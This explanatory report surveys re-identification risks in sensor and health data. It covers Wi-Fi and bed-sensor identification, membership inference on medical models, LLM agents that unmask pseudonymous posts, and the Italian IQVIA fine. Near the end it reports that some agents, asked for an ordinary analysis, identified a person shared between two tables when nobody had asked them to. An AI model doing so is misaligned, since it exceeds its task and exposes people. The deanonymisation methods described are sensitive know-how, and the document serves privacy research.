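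Living with others gives a person some anonymity in electricity meter data, because the household total doesn't show who was awake at 3 a.m. Motion sensors remove much of that anonymity, and a bed sensor removes more by recording a particular person's heartbeat.

One person accepts the terms, but the sensors also record carers, cleaners and visiting grandchildren. Children who live in the home can't agree to the terms, and the record may cover years of their childhood. Chen and colleagues' model has a spare label for anyone new who enters. In one of their examples, the model had been confusing two residents for several minutes when a third person came through the front door, yet it assigned all five of the newcomer's events correctly. A visitor can be easier to follow than the residents because the front door clearly marks the arrival.

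The auxiliary data needed to re-identify a carer probably already exists, because a care agency keeps a list of who visited which client and when. Anyone with that list and the sensor log could match the carer to each visit and see how long it lasted and which rooms the carer entered.

Deleting visitors' data can be difficult because a company would need some way to recognise visitors. Song and colleagues also tested their method in an office, where it assigned about 88% of three volunteers' events correctly. They removed other office workers' events as noise, but to identify those events they had to watch recordings from two infrared cameras.

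### Device traffic and Wi-Fi signals

Some of this information leaks from the home even if no company shares data. Encryption hides what a smart device sends, but not when it sends or how much. Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, monitored one flat for three weeks with the residents' consent. They acted as a neighbour with ordinary computing skills and cheap equipment, and used no machine learning. They inferred from the encrypted traffic when the resident woke up, worked, went out and slept.

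When two guests stayed overnight, their phones appeared as new devices, which let the team work out when the guests were there and when they slept, even though neither guest had bought any of the smart devices in the flat.

The test covered only one flat, with the receivers in its living room, so a neighbour might get a weaker signal. Only four of six devices showed up in the right direction. Inferring the daily routine required less precision, because a phone and laptop whose signals stop together every Tuesday morning suggest an absence, wherever in the flat they were.

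A virtual private network, which sends all traffic through an encrypted tunnel, only partly solves the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a system that inferred habits from traffic inside such a tunnel. One team it covers recommends padding the traffic with dummy data so that an observer can't tell busy periods from quiet ones.

Wi-Fi can record people who carry no device, because a body changes the radio waves that pass around it. Since Wi-Fi 5, devices have sent the router regular, unencrypted reports on how its signal reaches them, so that it can aim the signal better. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe used these reports to recognise people in *BFId*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers identify people through ordinary Wi-Fi routers with 99.5% accuracy*, the system reached that accuracy with 197 participants who walked through a room, and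 it needed neither special hardware nor access to the network. Physics World reports that a trained model would take only a few seconds to identify someone.

As with wrist recordings, an attacker can name someone only with an earlier recording labelled with that person's name. This is a real obstacle in a busy street but a much smaller one in a home, where the same few people walk past the router every day and the neighbours know their names. Accuracy on another day or in another room matters more than the headline figure.

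Other researchers can now check the result, because the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), where Todt and colleagues work, offers them its recordings of all 197 people for non-commercial use (KIT, *BFId Dataset*). *WhoFi* (2025), another study of recognising people by Wi-Fi, criticises some earlier work for using private data that nobody else could test.

Householders can do little about these signals. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) finds that most existing countermeasures lack formal guarantees and often make the connection worse. According to New Atlas' *Ordinary Wi-Fi can identify people with nearly 100% accuracy*, Todt and colleagues want privacy safeguards in IEEE 802.11bf, a Wi-Fi standard designed for sensing people and objects. Such safeguards could also protect guests and neighbours, who have no say in how someone else sets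 up a router.

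## Health models trained on sensor data and what they reveal about participants

A company can keep its recordings private and share only a model trained on them, or run the model itself and send customers the embeddings. Nobody outside the company then sees the recordings, but an attacker can still exploit the model if it has learned to tell people apart, or if it responds slightly differently to recordings it was trained on than to new ones.

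### How a bed-sensor model learns to recognise sleepers

BCG-FM, Eight Sleep's model of bed-sensor signals, is a foundation model, so developers can reuse it for many tasks without training a new one from scratch. Kjaer and colleagues report a dataset of 2.75 million hours from 145,985 people, 9,410 of whom appear only in later experiments and not in the training data.

The training method, participant-level contrastive learning, comes from *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023), which describes a model that Apple trained on data from its watches. In BCG-FM, each training step works like this:

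1. Pick 4,096 sleepers. For each one, take a minute of signal from one night and a minute from another night. No sleeper appears twice, so the training never treats two recordings of one person as recordings of strangers.
2. Split each minute into the slow movement of breathing and the faster movement of the heart.
3. Run the first minute through the network and the second through a slowly changing copy of it.
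4. Measure how similar each sleeper's first minute is to all 4,096 second minutes.
5. Adjust the network so that each first minute becomes more similar to its own partner and less similar to the other 4,095.

For sleeper *i*, the quantity to make as small as possible is the standard contrastive loss,

*L*ᵢ = −log [ e^(*s*ᵢᵢ / 0.04) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ᵢⱼ / 0.04) ],

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between sleeper *i*'s first minute and sleeper *j*'s second minute. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the network gives to the right partner. Suppose the right partner scores 0.2 higher than every stranger. It then gets e^5, or 148, times the weight of any one stranger, but there are 4,095 strangers, so its probability is only 3.5%. With a lead of 0.4 the probability is 84%. Kjaer and colleagues also run the comparison in the other direction, from second minute to first, and add a small term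 that keeps the embeddings spread out.

Each training step is therefore a closed-set matching test with 4,096 candidates, and training runs for 278,000 steps. To succeed, the network must ignore what changes from night to night, such as sleeping position, and measure what stays the same, such as how strongly the heartbeat moves the body. Age, weight and long-term illness also change little between nights, which helps explain why the embeddings predict them well.

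Kjaer and colleagues then tested identity retrieval on people who were not in the training data. The closest match came from the right person 92.5% of the time. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.934, which is the average of a score that is 1 when the right person comes first, 1/2 when second, 1/3 when third and so on. The 7.5% of searches that failed must therefore have averaged about 0.12, close to the score for eighth place, so the right person was often well down the list in those searches.

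Training with more sleepers per step made the model better at both identifying people and estimating their age. Going from 384 to 4,096 sleepers raised correct matches from 90.0% to 92.5% and cut the error of a simple age estimate from 4.4 years to 3.8. But the gain in matching was small and uneven. The match rate was slightly lower with 2,304 sleepers than with 1,536.

Kjaer and colleagues don't report how many candidates each search had, so the 92.5% can't be extended to a bed company's whole customer base. As with the wrist sensors, the model may also partly recognise the device. Although none of the test beds were in the training data, the model could still tell them apart by their mattresses or sensors, so accuracy could fall if Maria bought a new bed.

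In the test, the model matched recordings of people who weren't in its training data, so anyone who obtains it could use it to match nameless recordings of other sleepers.

### What embeddings keep

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the embeddings in *Biosignal Fingerprinting* "privacy-preserving" because recipients don't see the original signal. But the model includes a decoder that turns the embeddings back into approximate waveforms, and it can produce an ECG from the embedding of a pulse recording. They trained the model on 3.41 million pairs of ten-second ECG and pulse recordings, and also trained it to give similar results for recordings of the same person made at different times. They used the embeddings to estimate age and sex, but didn't test whether the embeddings could identify people. Their privacy claim therefore depends on withholding the original signal, which the decoder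 can partly restore.

A model's embeddings can reveal who a participant is even if the model was trained for another purpose. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) tested this on a brain-signal model. Given embeddings from a recording session it had not trained on, a simple classifier identified which of 15 people they came from 48% of the time. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time, and accuracy fell to that level when the researchers shuffled the identity labels. The type of signal also matters. In Apple's models, one person's recordings formed tighter clusters for ECG than for pulse.

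Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, ran several attacks on embeddings from three brain-signal models. The results differed by attack:

- Matching an embedding to a person worked only if the attacker already had recordings of that person for comparison.
- Inferring the strength of someone's brain rhythms at different frequencies worked even for people whose data the attacker had never seen.
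- Membership inference was weak. It had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.70, where AUC is the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random member of the training data than to a random non-member, and 0.50 is guessing.

A company that tested only for membership could conclude that these embeddings were safe to share. Adding noise to the embeddings made people harder to match but left their brain rhythms readable. Tai doesn't claim that an attacker could recover the original recordings or diagnose an illness, so it is unclear how much harm the leak could do.

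Some uses may not need identity information. *Teaching PPG How not Who* (2026) studies pulse models that learn by imitating an ECG model. It argues that a watch calibrated to its wearer needs to track changes in that wearer, but that the usual training uses much of the model's capacity to encode who the wearer is. A model that tracks one person's heart over time might therefore lose some identity information with little effect on its performance. This would be harder for a model that estimates age or detects diabetes, because it relies on features that stay stable for months.

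### Was she in the training data?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a named person's recording and tests whether it was used to train a model. Suppose a telehealth company has Maria's ECG and wants to know whether she took part in a hospital study whose data trained a public model. The company sends the ECG to the model and checks how confident the prediction is. Models are often slightly more confident on their training data, so unusually high confidence would suggest that Maria was in the study.

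How much someone's presence in a model's training data reveals about them depends on who else was in the data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so finding out that someone was included reveals that they had cancer too. Membership in BCG-FM's training data would reveal little more than that someone slept on an Eight Sleep bed.

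*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting whether a person's data was used in training isn't enough to show a privacy risk, and that the attack would be far more worrying if it needed much less information about the person. This is a good objection for hospital records, because an attacker who needs most of a patient's record already knows the patient's diagnoses. It is weaker for sensor data, because an ECG from a watch doesn't show that its owner joined a heart failure study, and the attack could reveal that.

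### An audit of ECG models

In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tested membership inference attacks on four types of ECG model. Largely the same team ran the 2025 ECG linkage attack. They trained each type separately on five public ECG collections. Two types are contrastive and learn to match two altered versions of the same ten-second segment, whereas BCG-FM learns to match two nights from the same person. The other two are masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of the signal.

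The attacker had one of three levels of access:

- With scores only, the attacker gets one number for each ten-second stretch, such as how accurately the model filled in the hidden parts.
- With repeated scores and some people whose membership is known, the attacker trains a small neural network on each person's average score, spread, maximum and 90th percentile.
- With embeddings, the attacker averages those of one person and measures how close the result is to the five nearest people known to be in the training data.

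All three attacks pool evidence from up to 2,000 stretches per person. The first averages the 50 highest scores, because a few unusual heartbeats may give someone away even if the rest look ordinary. Wang and colleagues then set a threshold meant to flag only 1% of non-members by mistake, and counted how many members the attack still found. These are the results with access to embeddings:

| ECG collection | Members tested (inferred) | Contrastive, SimCLR | Contrastive, TS2Vec | Masked, CNN | Masked, transformer |
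|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB | 7 | 100% | 100% | 57.1% | 28.6% |
| CHFDB | 7 | 100% | 100% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| LTDB | 3 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| MITDB | 23 | 34.8% | 30.4% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| SHAREE | 69 | 26.1% | 27.5% | 14.5% | 5.8% |

The second column is an inference from the percentages. For example, 57.1%, 42.9%, 28.6% and 14.3% are four, three, two and one out of seven, so "perfect" detection probably means seven out of seven people.

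Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of members and non-members, and about seven non-members are too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate. Even if the attack flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 35%. The results for SHAREE are more reliable, and there the attack identified up to about a quarter of the members.

Wang and colleagues conclude that small, uniform groups are most at risk. The table mostly fits this, although LTDB, probably the smallest collection, had lower rates than the two with seven members. With three people, that difference could easily be chance.

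Hiding the embeddings helped in the largest collection but not reliably in the small ones. Using only scores, the attack on SHAREE identified 13.7% of members for one contrastive model and none for the other three models. On BUTQDB, it identified 80% of members for the same type of contrastive model and 66.7% for one of the masked autoencoders, compared with 57.1% using that autoencoder's embeddings. A masked autoencoder's score may reveal so much because it measures performance on the same task the model was trained to do on its training data.

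The attack that used a trained network sometimes did worse than the plain score. For that masked autoencoder on BUTQDB, it found only half as many members as the plain score did. The attack network had data from very few people to learn from.

Even the attacks with better-measured results would wrongly identify many people as participants in a search where most people are not in the training data. For the insurer with 1,000 customers, 10 of whom are in the training data, an attack that finds 26% of participants and wrongly flags 1% of non-participants would flag about three participants and ten other people.

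### Members, or patients of the same hospital?

The audit's main weakness is that Wang and colleagues took the non-members from other ECG collections, since training had used nearly everyone in the original one. As in the team's earlier linkage attack, traces of the different recorders may have remained in the data. The membership attack may therefore have detected which collection a recording came from rather than whether the model had trained on it.

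Suppose Maria's neighbour went to the same clinic and wore the same recorder, but declined to join the study. If the attack also flags the neighbour, it is only picking up on data from the clinic. The audit included nobody like this neighbour, so its results can't show whether the attack detects who took part in the study or only who went to the clinic.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that revealing which hospital someone's recording came from is a privacy risk in itself. That is true if the attacker found the recording in a leak and doesn't know its origin, but it gives no new information to an attacker who got a named ECG from the hospital's own files.

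The audit also provides little evidence about BCG-FM. Membership inference works only if a model performs differently on its training data than on new data. BCG-FM can match people who were not in its training data, which shows that it generalises well but not how much information it retains about the people who were. Kjaer and colleagues did not run a membership test.

### A few patients at high risk

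Knolle and colleagues avoided the audit's weakness in their main tests. They used seven datasets: five of medical images, one of 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 people, and one of 418,007 emergency-department records. For each dataset they trained 200 diagnostic models, each on a random half of the patients. Each patient was therefore included in the training data for about 100 models and left out for about 100 others, and both groups of models were trained on patients from the same dataset.

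For each record, they compared how confident the two groups of models were in the correct diagnosis. They converted the confidence to log-odds, which are roughly bell-shaped, and calculated

AUC = Φ[ (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₀²) ],

where *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ are the mean and standard deviation for models that trained on the record, *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are those for models that did not, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose models are typically 95% confident about Maria's ECG if they trained on it and 73% if they did not. These are log-odds of about 3 and 1, and with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both groups the AUC is 0.99. If the second figure were 94.8% instead of 73%, the AUC would be 0.52.

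Each patient with several records is assigned the highest score among them, since recognising one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the training data. Taking the highest raises scores slightly by chance, but with 200 models the random error in an unaffected record's AUC is only about 0.04, so chance can't explain scores close to 1.

On average, the attack did little better than guessing, but in every dataset it was highly successful against a small number of patients. An average can hide such patients. If one patient in 1,000 has an AUC of 0.99 and everyone else has 0.51, the average is still 0.51. In a Technical University of Munich announcement (TUM, 2026), Knolle says that earlier assessments "have only ever measured the average risk across all patients".

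Those near-perfect scores are for an attacker who knows how models respond to each record when they have been trained on it and when they have not. A real attacker has to estimate this by training reference models or finding existing ones. Knolle and colleagues tried a more realistic attack on two public chest X-ray models, using one ready-made reference model and no specialised hardware, and got AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. In this test the members and non-members did come from different hospitals, so the attack, like the ECG audit, may partly have detected the hospital.

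An attacker doesn't always need the whole record, which partly answers the objection that membership inference only works for someone who already knows everything about the patient. Some patients in the ECG dataset remained highly exposed when the attacker had only one of the 12 leads, the one that a smartwatch ECG most resembles. Some emergency patients also remained highly exposed when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

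### Larger models and unusual patients

Knolle and colleagues found that larger models expose more patients. In a dataset of about 16,500 skin images, no image had an AUC of at least 0.95 with the smallest model. The share rose to one in 10,000 with a larger model of the same type, one in 1,000 with a much larger transformer, and one in 10 with that transformer and sharper images.

The last step, a hundredfold increase, came from doubling the width and height of the images, not from a bigger model. The extra detail probably made individual images easier to memorise. If sensor models behave similarly, a higher sampling rate could increase the risk even when the model stays the same size, but Knolle and colleagues did not test this.

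Some groups were overrepresented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency-department data, records from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared more than twice as often as expected. Records from Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected, and those from cancer patients 18% more often. In the mammogram data, images with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, even though the models were trained only to estimate breast density.

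Knolle and colleagues attribute this partly to group size. A model can learn a general rule for common cases but may have to memorise rare ones to get them right. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) points to similar findings for generative medical models, in which memorisation depends on how rare and distinctive a sample is. This puts people with rare diseases at greater risk, because they are easier to detect and their membership in a study often reveals the disease.

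Removing unusual patients from the training data would protect them, but the model would work less well for people like them. Knolle and colleagues instead recommend differential privacy during training, strict control over who can use the model, or both.

### Leaving the data on the device

Federated learning tries to avoid collecting the recordings in one place. In its basic form it works as follows:

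1. A server sends the current model to many people's devices.
2. Each device trains the model for a while on its owner's data.
3. The devices send back the changed model weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, but not the data.
4. The server averages the weights and sends out the new version.

Together the devices look for the weights *w* that minimise the average error,

*F*(*w*) = (1/*K*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*w*),

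where *K* is the number of people and *f*ᵢ(*w*) is the model's error on person *i*'s data. A thief who breaks into the server finds no recordings. But Knolle and colleagues point out that federated learning gives no protection against their attack, which needs only the finished model. The weights that each device sends back may also identify its owner.

Malcolm, Uribe and Yamagami (2025), in *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding*, tested whether a model trained on a person's muscle signals can be linked back to that person. Participants steered a cursor with their forearm muscles while 64 electrodes recorded the electrical activity (EMG). A small model with 128 weights turned the signals into cursor movements and was updated about every 20 seconds. The hypothetical attacker has stolen several versions of each person's model, knows whose they are, and tries to identify whose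 model another version is.

Malcolm and colleagues first ran a simulation with existing recordings of 14 people. When each person had a separately trained model, an attacker correctly identified all 14. With federated learning, the attacker identified none, and the models also followed the intended movements slightly better.

Both results are less striking than they look. For the separate models, the attacker's labelled examples included versions saved 20 seconds before or after the one to identify, which made the task easy. For the federated models, the attacker scored zero, which is worse than the one in 14 expected from guessing. A likely reason is that everyone's model had become almost the same. Holding back one version for the test left its owner with five examples and everyone else with six, so a classifier that could not tell the models apart would tend to choose the wrong person.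 The result shows that the weights revealed almost nothing, but not that the attacker would do worse than guessing.

The team then ran a live experiment with 16 people. Federated learning still gave more privacy, with identification rates 25 to 33 percentage points lower than for separate models, but the cursor was much harder to control. Its speed error was more than 40 centimetres per second higher than with separate models, whereas in the simulation federated learning had reduced the error by less than a quarter of a centimetre per second.

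The federated models' privacy and poor control may have had the same cause. The models stayed close to their starting weights, so they learned little about each person's muscles that an attacker could extract or that could help control the device. The laboratory also had equipment for only one participant at a time, so the server could not average several people's updates and instead blended each person's weights with those left by earlier participants. The experiment shows that this workaround performed badly, but it does not show that federated learning fails whenever people use a device live.

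A bed company would face a different problem if it tried to train a model like BCG-FM this way. The contrastive loss compares each sleeper's recordings with those of thousands of other people, but each bed holds recordings of only one or two people. The server would probably have to collect embeddings from every bed or send other people's embeddings to each one, and BCG-FM's test shows how well such embeddings identify people.

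## Language models that match pseudonymous text to people

To identify the person behind an anonymous heartbeat recording, an attacker needs a named recording of the same person's heart. Text is easier to trace because it often mentions facts that a stranger can look up. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), clinical notes hold much of the information in an electronic health record. These notes can include sensor readings, and studies that use wearables may also collect diaries and interview answers. *PrivMeSA* (2026) describes a test in which a language model reads messages about an emergency patient, extracts details such as vital signs and the main complaint, and searches a registry of 205,504 patients for them.

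People also publish a great deal about themselves. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives examples from Strava, a website where people share their runs. Security staff for world leaders uploaded jogs that started and ended at the leaders' hotels before the leaders arrived, and other uploads revealed the patrol schedule of several French nuclear-armed submarines.

Collecting such auxiliary data used to take a lot of work. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, argue that removing names protected people because re-identification was laborious, not because it was impossible. They gave an agent, a language model that can search the web by itself, 40 search histories from the AOL file, in which reporters had traced one user in 2006. The agent named 10 people. Ko and colleagues had picked histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or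 interests, so the rate for ordinary users would be lower.

### From posts to a match

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, based their attack on the one against Netflix, but it starts from ordinary posts instead of a table of ratings. It has four steps:

1. Extract: a language model reads everything a person has posted and writes a short profile, with details such as city, job and hobbies.
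2. Search: software turns each profile into an embedding and finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target's.
3. Reason: a language model compares the target with this shortlist and picks the best match, or none.
4. Calibrate: the attack ranks its matches by confidence and discards the doubtful ones.

The last step lets the attacker accept lower recall (the share of targets matched correctly) in exchange for higher precision (the share of the remaining matches that are correct).

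Lermen and colleagues needed people whose identity they already knew, so they built three datasets and did not attack truly pseudonymous forum accounts. The first dataset has 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. A language model removed names and links from the forum accounts, and the attack had to find the account that matched each profile among about 89,000. The other two datasets test record matching on Reddit, a discussion site. The second compares users' posts in the main film community with their posts in smaller film communities, and the third compares comments that the same person wrote at least a year apart.

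| Test | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision, older method | Recall at 99% precision, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit, film communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit, a year apart | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

They also give 33.0% for what appears to be the same LinkedIn test. If the attacker accepts 90% precision, recall rises to about 55% for LinkedIn and 8.5% for the film communities. The film result depends heavily on how many films users had discussed in both places. At 90% precision, the attack matched 3.1% of users with only one such film, but 48.1% of those with at least ten.

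The comparison with the older method, an adaptation of the Netflix attack, is uneven. In the LinkedIn test, the older method used only a list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages. In the test with the one-year gap, it used only the communities each person had posted in. Both methods used the same extracted reviews only in the film test, where the language models' advantage was smallest. Much of their advantage therefore seems to come from using text that the older method couldn't process.

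Ko and colleagues compared general-purpose agents with the original Netflix method on film ratings, which are already in columns, as sensor data is. Each test used a group of 1,000 subscribers. Given eight of a subscriber's ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 99.0% of the time and the older method 98.8%. Given two ratings, GPT-5 reached 79.2%, Claude 4.5 reached 53.3%, and the older method reached at most 60.2%. The agents were not always more accurate, but they needed only general instructions in plain English, so someone without the skill to design a matching method could run the attack.

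### More candidates and absent targets

Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with pools of different sizes. These are the recall figures at 90% precision:

| Candidates | Recall |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 45.1% |
| 100 million (forecast) | 27.4% |

The forecasts come from a straight line fitted to the measured results,

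recall = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*),

where *N* is the number of candidates and recall is in per cent. Every tenfold increase costs about nine points. The basic walking attack on the national survey lost accuracy much faster as the pool grew. Still, nobody has shown that the line stays straight beyond 89,000, and the forecast for 100 million assumes that it does for another three factors of ten.

All these targets had a match in the pool. In a further test on Reddit, Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 targets who had none. They report at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 has a match.

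The data can't support that conclusion. With so few real matches, one false match among the 5,000 would lower the estimated precision to well below 90%, so the attack must have made none at that threshold. But zero out of 5,000 is compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 0.06%, and at that rate only about 1.5% of the matches would be correct. The 9% figure is much more reliable when at least 6% of the targets are in the pool.

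### What a name costs

Lermen and colleagues also ran an agent that searched the open web. They gave it edited profiles of 338 Hacker News users, and it correctly named 226 (67%) and wrongly named 25. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The researchers estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work. These users had once linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden.

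A harder test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had redacted and published. The agent named 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and gave two other names that Lermen and colleagues judged wrong. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews in the collection, most of them with people in other jobs, and verified 43 matches (3.4%). Scientists are probably easier to find because they publish papers about the work they describe.

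### German discharge letters

A hospital can remove identifying details from its text before anyone outside sees it, but one detector may not be enough. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97% of them.

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, therefore combined 13 detectors and replaced whatever any of them marked. They used either an invented name, called a surrogate, or a plain label such as "person". They measured detection, usefulness and attacks on the same documents, including 400 German discharge letters. These are the results for surrogates in the letters:

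| Measure | Original letters | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of people by name | 2,800 | 1 |
| Score for extracting medications | 0.371 | 0.346 |
| Score for recognising sections of a letter | 0.749 | 0.677 |
| Attacker ranks the right person first | 2.73% | 0% |

The medication score comes from a version with all 15 detectors tested. Labels reduced the score for recognising sections by 0.038, compared with 0.072 for surrogates. The 13 detectors also marked about 13% of the words they should have left alone. An attacker who could train on labelled examples ranked the right person first in 0.71% of 138 searches, or about one search, which is no better than guessing among 207 people.

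In a blog post of the same title, Maier (2026) says that pseudonymising clinical text this way "has become very safe". The detection result supports this, but the attack result adds little support because the attack barely worked even on the original letters. The attack links documents by the words around a name, but more than half of the people appeared in only one letter.

The better evidence that replacement stops this attack comes from 58,636 e-mails from the energy company Enron. The attack ranked the right person first 72% of the time before replacement and 0.93% afterwards, or 3.94% with training, compared with 0.03% for guessing. But the detectors also marked 38% of the ordinary words in the e-mails, a serious drawback for anyone who wants to study them.

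Maier and colleagues then replaced only text that at least two detectors had marked. The number of names left in the e-mails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the attack's success rate rose to 5.09%. Maier concludes that hospitals should focus on finding every name rather than on cleverer replacements.

The letters had already been de-identified, so the team inserted artificial names for the detectors to find. About 85% of the words marked as identifiers were dates. The team deliberately left these unchanged, and the near-perfect detection rate for names doesn't cover them.

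### Public posts and cleaned letters

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of text. Lermen and colleagues' targets wrote freely in public about their jobs, cities and interests, and many of the same facts appeared in another public profile. Discharge letters resemble each other, and few patients describe their hospital stays online. Maier and colleagues also tested only attacks that depend on names and nearby words, so their results don't show how well an agent could identify patients by searching the web for the facts in a letter.

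Removing names protects people much less when the text is full of searchable facts. Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people with a public web presence, and the best agents named 47% to 48% of them. They then tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one agent had identified the person. Masking names of people, places and organisations reduced the agents' average accuracy only from 75% to 62%. Replacing identifying facts with false ones reduced it to 34%, but researchers can't rely on an interview that contains false facts. Rewriting the text may work better. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), agents named between 0% and 26% of 53 people from rewritten interviews, depending on the rewriting method and the agent.

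Real clinical notes still contain clues to patients' identities after identifiers are removed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, removed identifiers from 222,949 notes from a New York hospital and trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient, such as sex, neighbourhood and type of insurance. The model got the sex right more than 99.7% of the time. They then picked a patient at random from those who matched the guesses. This found the right person at most 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% when they used the most common answer for each fact instead of the model's guesses.

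That is 37 times better than the baseline, but still a low rate, even though the attacker had the hospital's complete patient list and a model trained on its notes. Two of the six facts were the year and month of the note, which a voter list would not include. However, the attacker didn't search the web for unusual accidents or hobbies mentioned in the notes, as an agent could. The risk to a patient whose accident made the local news could be much higher than average.

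### Agents and sensor records

The closest 2026 test on sensor data used phone locations. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of location data around their real homes and workplaces. AI agents worked out each person's two addresses from the data, then searched public registers and websites to identify the person. They returned 19 names, 18 of them correct, and so identified 42% of the participants. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, or about $5.35 per correct name. The researchers had already checked by hand and found that public sources were enough to identify 25 of the 43.

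A 2007 attack that used fixed rules and a telephone directory had identified only about 5% of 172 drivers. Those drivers differ too much from the participants here for a direct comparison, and real location data may be noisier than simulated data. Participants listed in a public residential register were easier to identify. The agents could fail to identify someone who lived in a block of flats, even when they had the right address.

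No 2026 study appears to have given such an agent recordings from watches, heart monitors or electricity meters. The location result doesn't apply to these recordings, because no public register links names to heartbeats or half-hourly power use the way some link names to home addresses.

Agents could strengthen existing attacks on sensor data. Most matches in the national activity survey depended on demographic details. An employer probably doesn't know Maria's birthplace or household income, but a language model might infer them from her posts for a few dollars.

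An agent may also identify someone when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of small invented tables that had one person in common, and asked for an ordinary analysis. Depending on the type of data, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 14 to 16 of 20 cases, and GPT-5 did so in none to five. Instructing the agents to protect privacy prevented nearly all of these identifications but made the analysis somewhat worse. A researcher who has promised not to re-identify anyone could therefore still receive a match.

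Dates are a more immediate problem for publishers who release text and sensor data together. Suppose a study shifts the dates of Maria's step counts but leaves the true admission date in her discharge letter. Anyone can work out the shift by comparing that date with the day her steps drop to almost nothing, then restore the real dates of her whole record.

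## The 2026 IQVIA decision and the legal test of anonymity

Researchers can test whether people in a dataset are identifiable by trying to identify them, but regulators usually have to decide without such a test. Their decision matters because European data protection law does not apply to anonymous data. On 23 September 2026 Italy's regulator, the Garante, ruled that a database covering about one million patients was not anonymous, and fined IQVIA Solutions Italy €7 million. The company belongs to a multinational group that analyses health data for drug companies and researchers. The records came from family doctors, not sensors, but like the data in a watch account, they linked years of each person's history to a single code.

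### How the records reached IQVIA

Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, describes the route the data took:

1. About 800 family doctors used the same practice software. An add-on that IQVIA had commissioned extracted their patients' records and transmitted them. In return, IQVIA paid for the doctors' software subscriptions.
2. The records arrived in a temporary database. Every six months an extract went to SIMG, a scientific society of family doctors.
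3. IQVIA converted a second stream to its own format, applied further privacy measures and loaded it into its main database.
4. Drug companies commissioned studies from this database and received aggregated reports.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published an English summary of the decision, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026). According to the summary, each patient's code was linked to their year of birth, sex, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations, vaccinations and location data. Some of the data went back to 2001. The Garante found that IQVIA could follow each patient over time because the code stayed the same, and that the code and the detailed data together made it possible to single patients out.

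By a rough calculation, an attacker would need only a few facts to single out a patient's record. A million patients divided among 800 doctors is 1,250 per doctor. If those are spread evenly over 90 birth years and two sexes, about seven patients of the same doctor share a birth year and sex. If the location gives only one of Italy's roughly 110 provinces, about 50 patients share all three details. If each further fact an acquaintance knows, such as a broken wrist in 2014 or a vaccination the next year, rules out nine in ten of the other patients, two such facts would usually leave one record. Without the lasting code, the broken wrist and the vaccination would be in separate records, and the acquaintance could not combine them.

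### What the Garante found and what it did not allege

According to the Board's summary, the finding was that someone with reasonably available means could have isolated individual patients in the data and "potentially" worked out who they were. Neither that summary nor Sky TG24's *Iqvia, 7 mln di multa dal Garante per la gestione dei dati* (2026) alleges that anyone had re-identified a patient from the coded records.

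Some patients could be identified without any re-identification, because the database also contained directly identifying information on about 3,370 people, roughly one in 300, along with health data on about 3,080 of them. imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026) lists the identifiers as names, tax codes, addresses and contact details. IQVIA had separately notified the Garante of a personal data breach, and the Garante dealt with both matters together.

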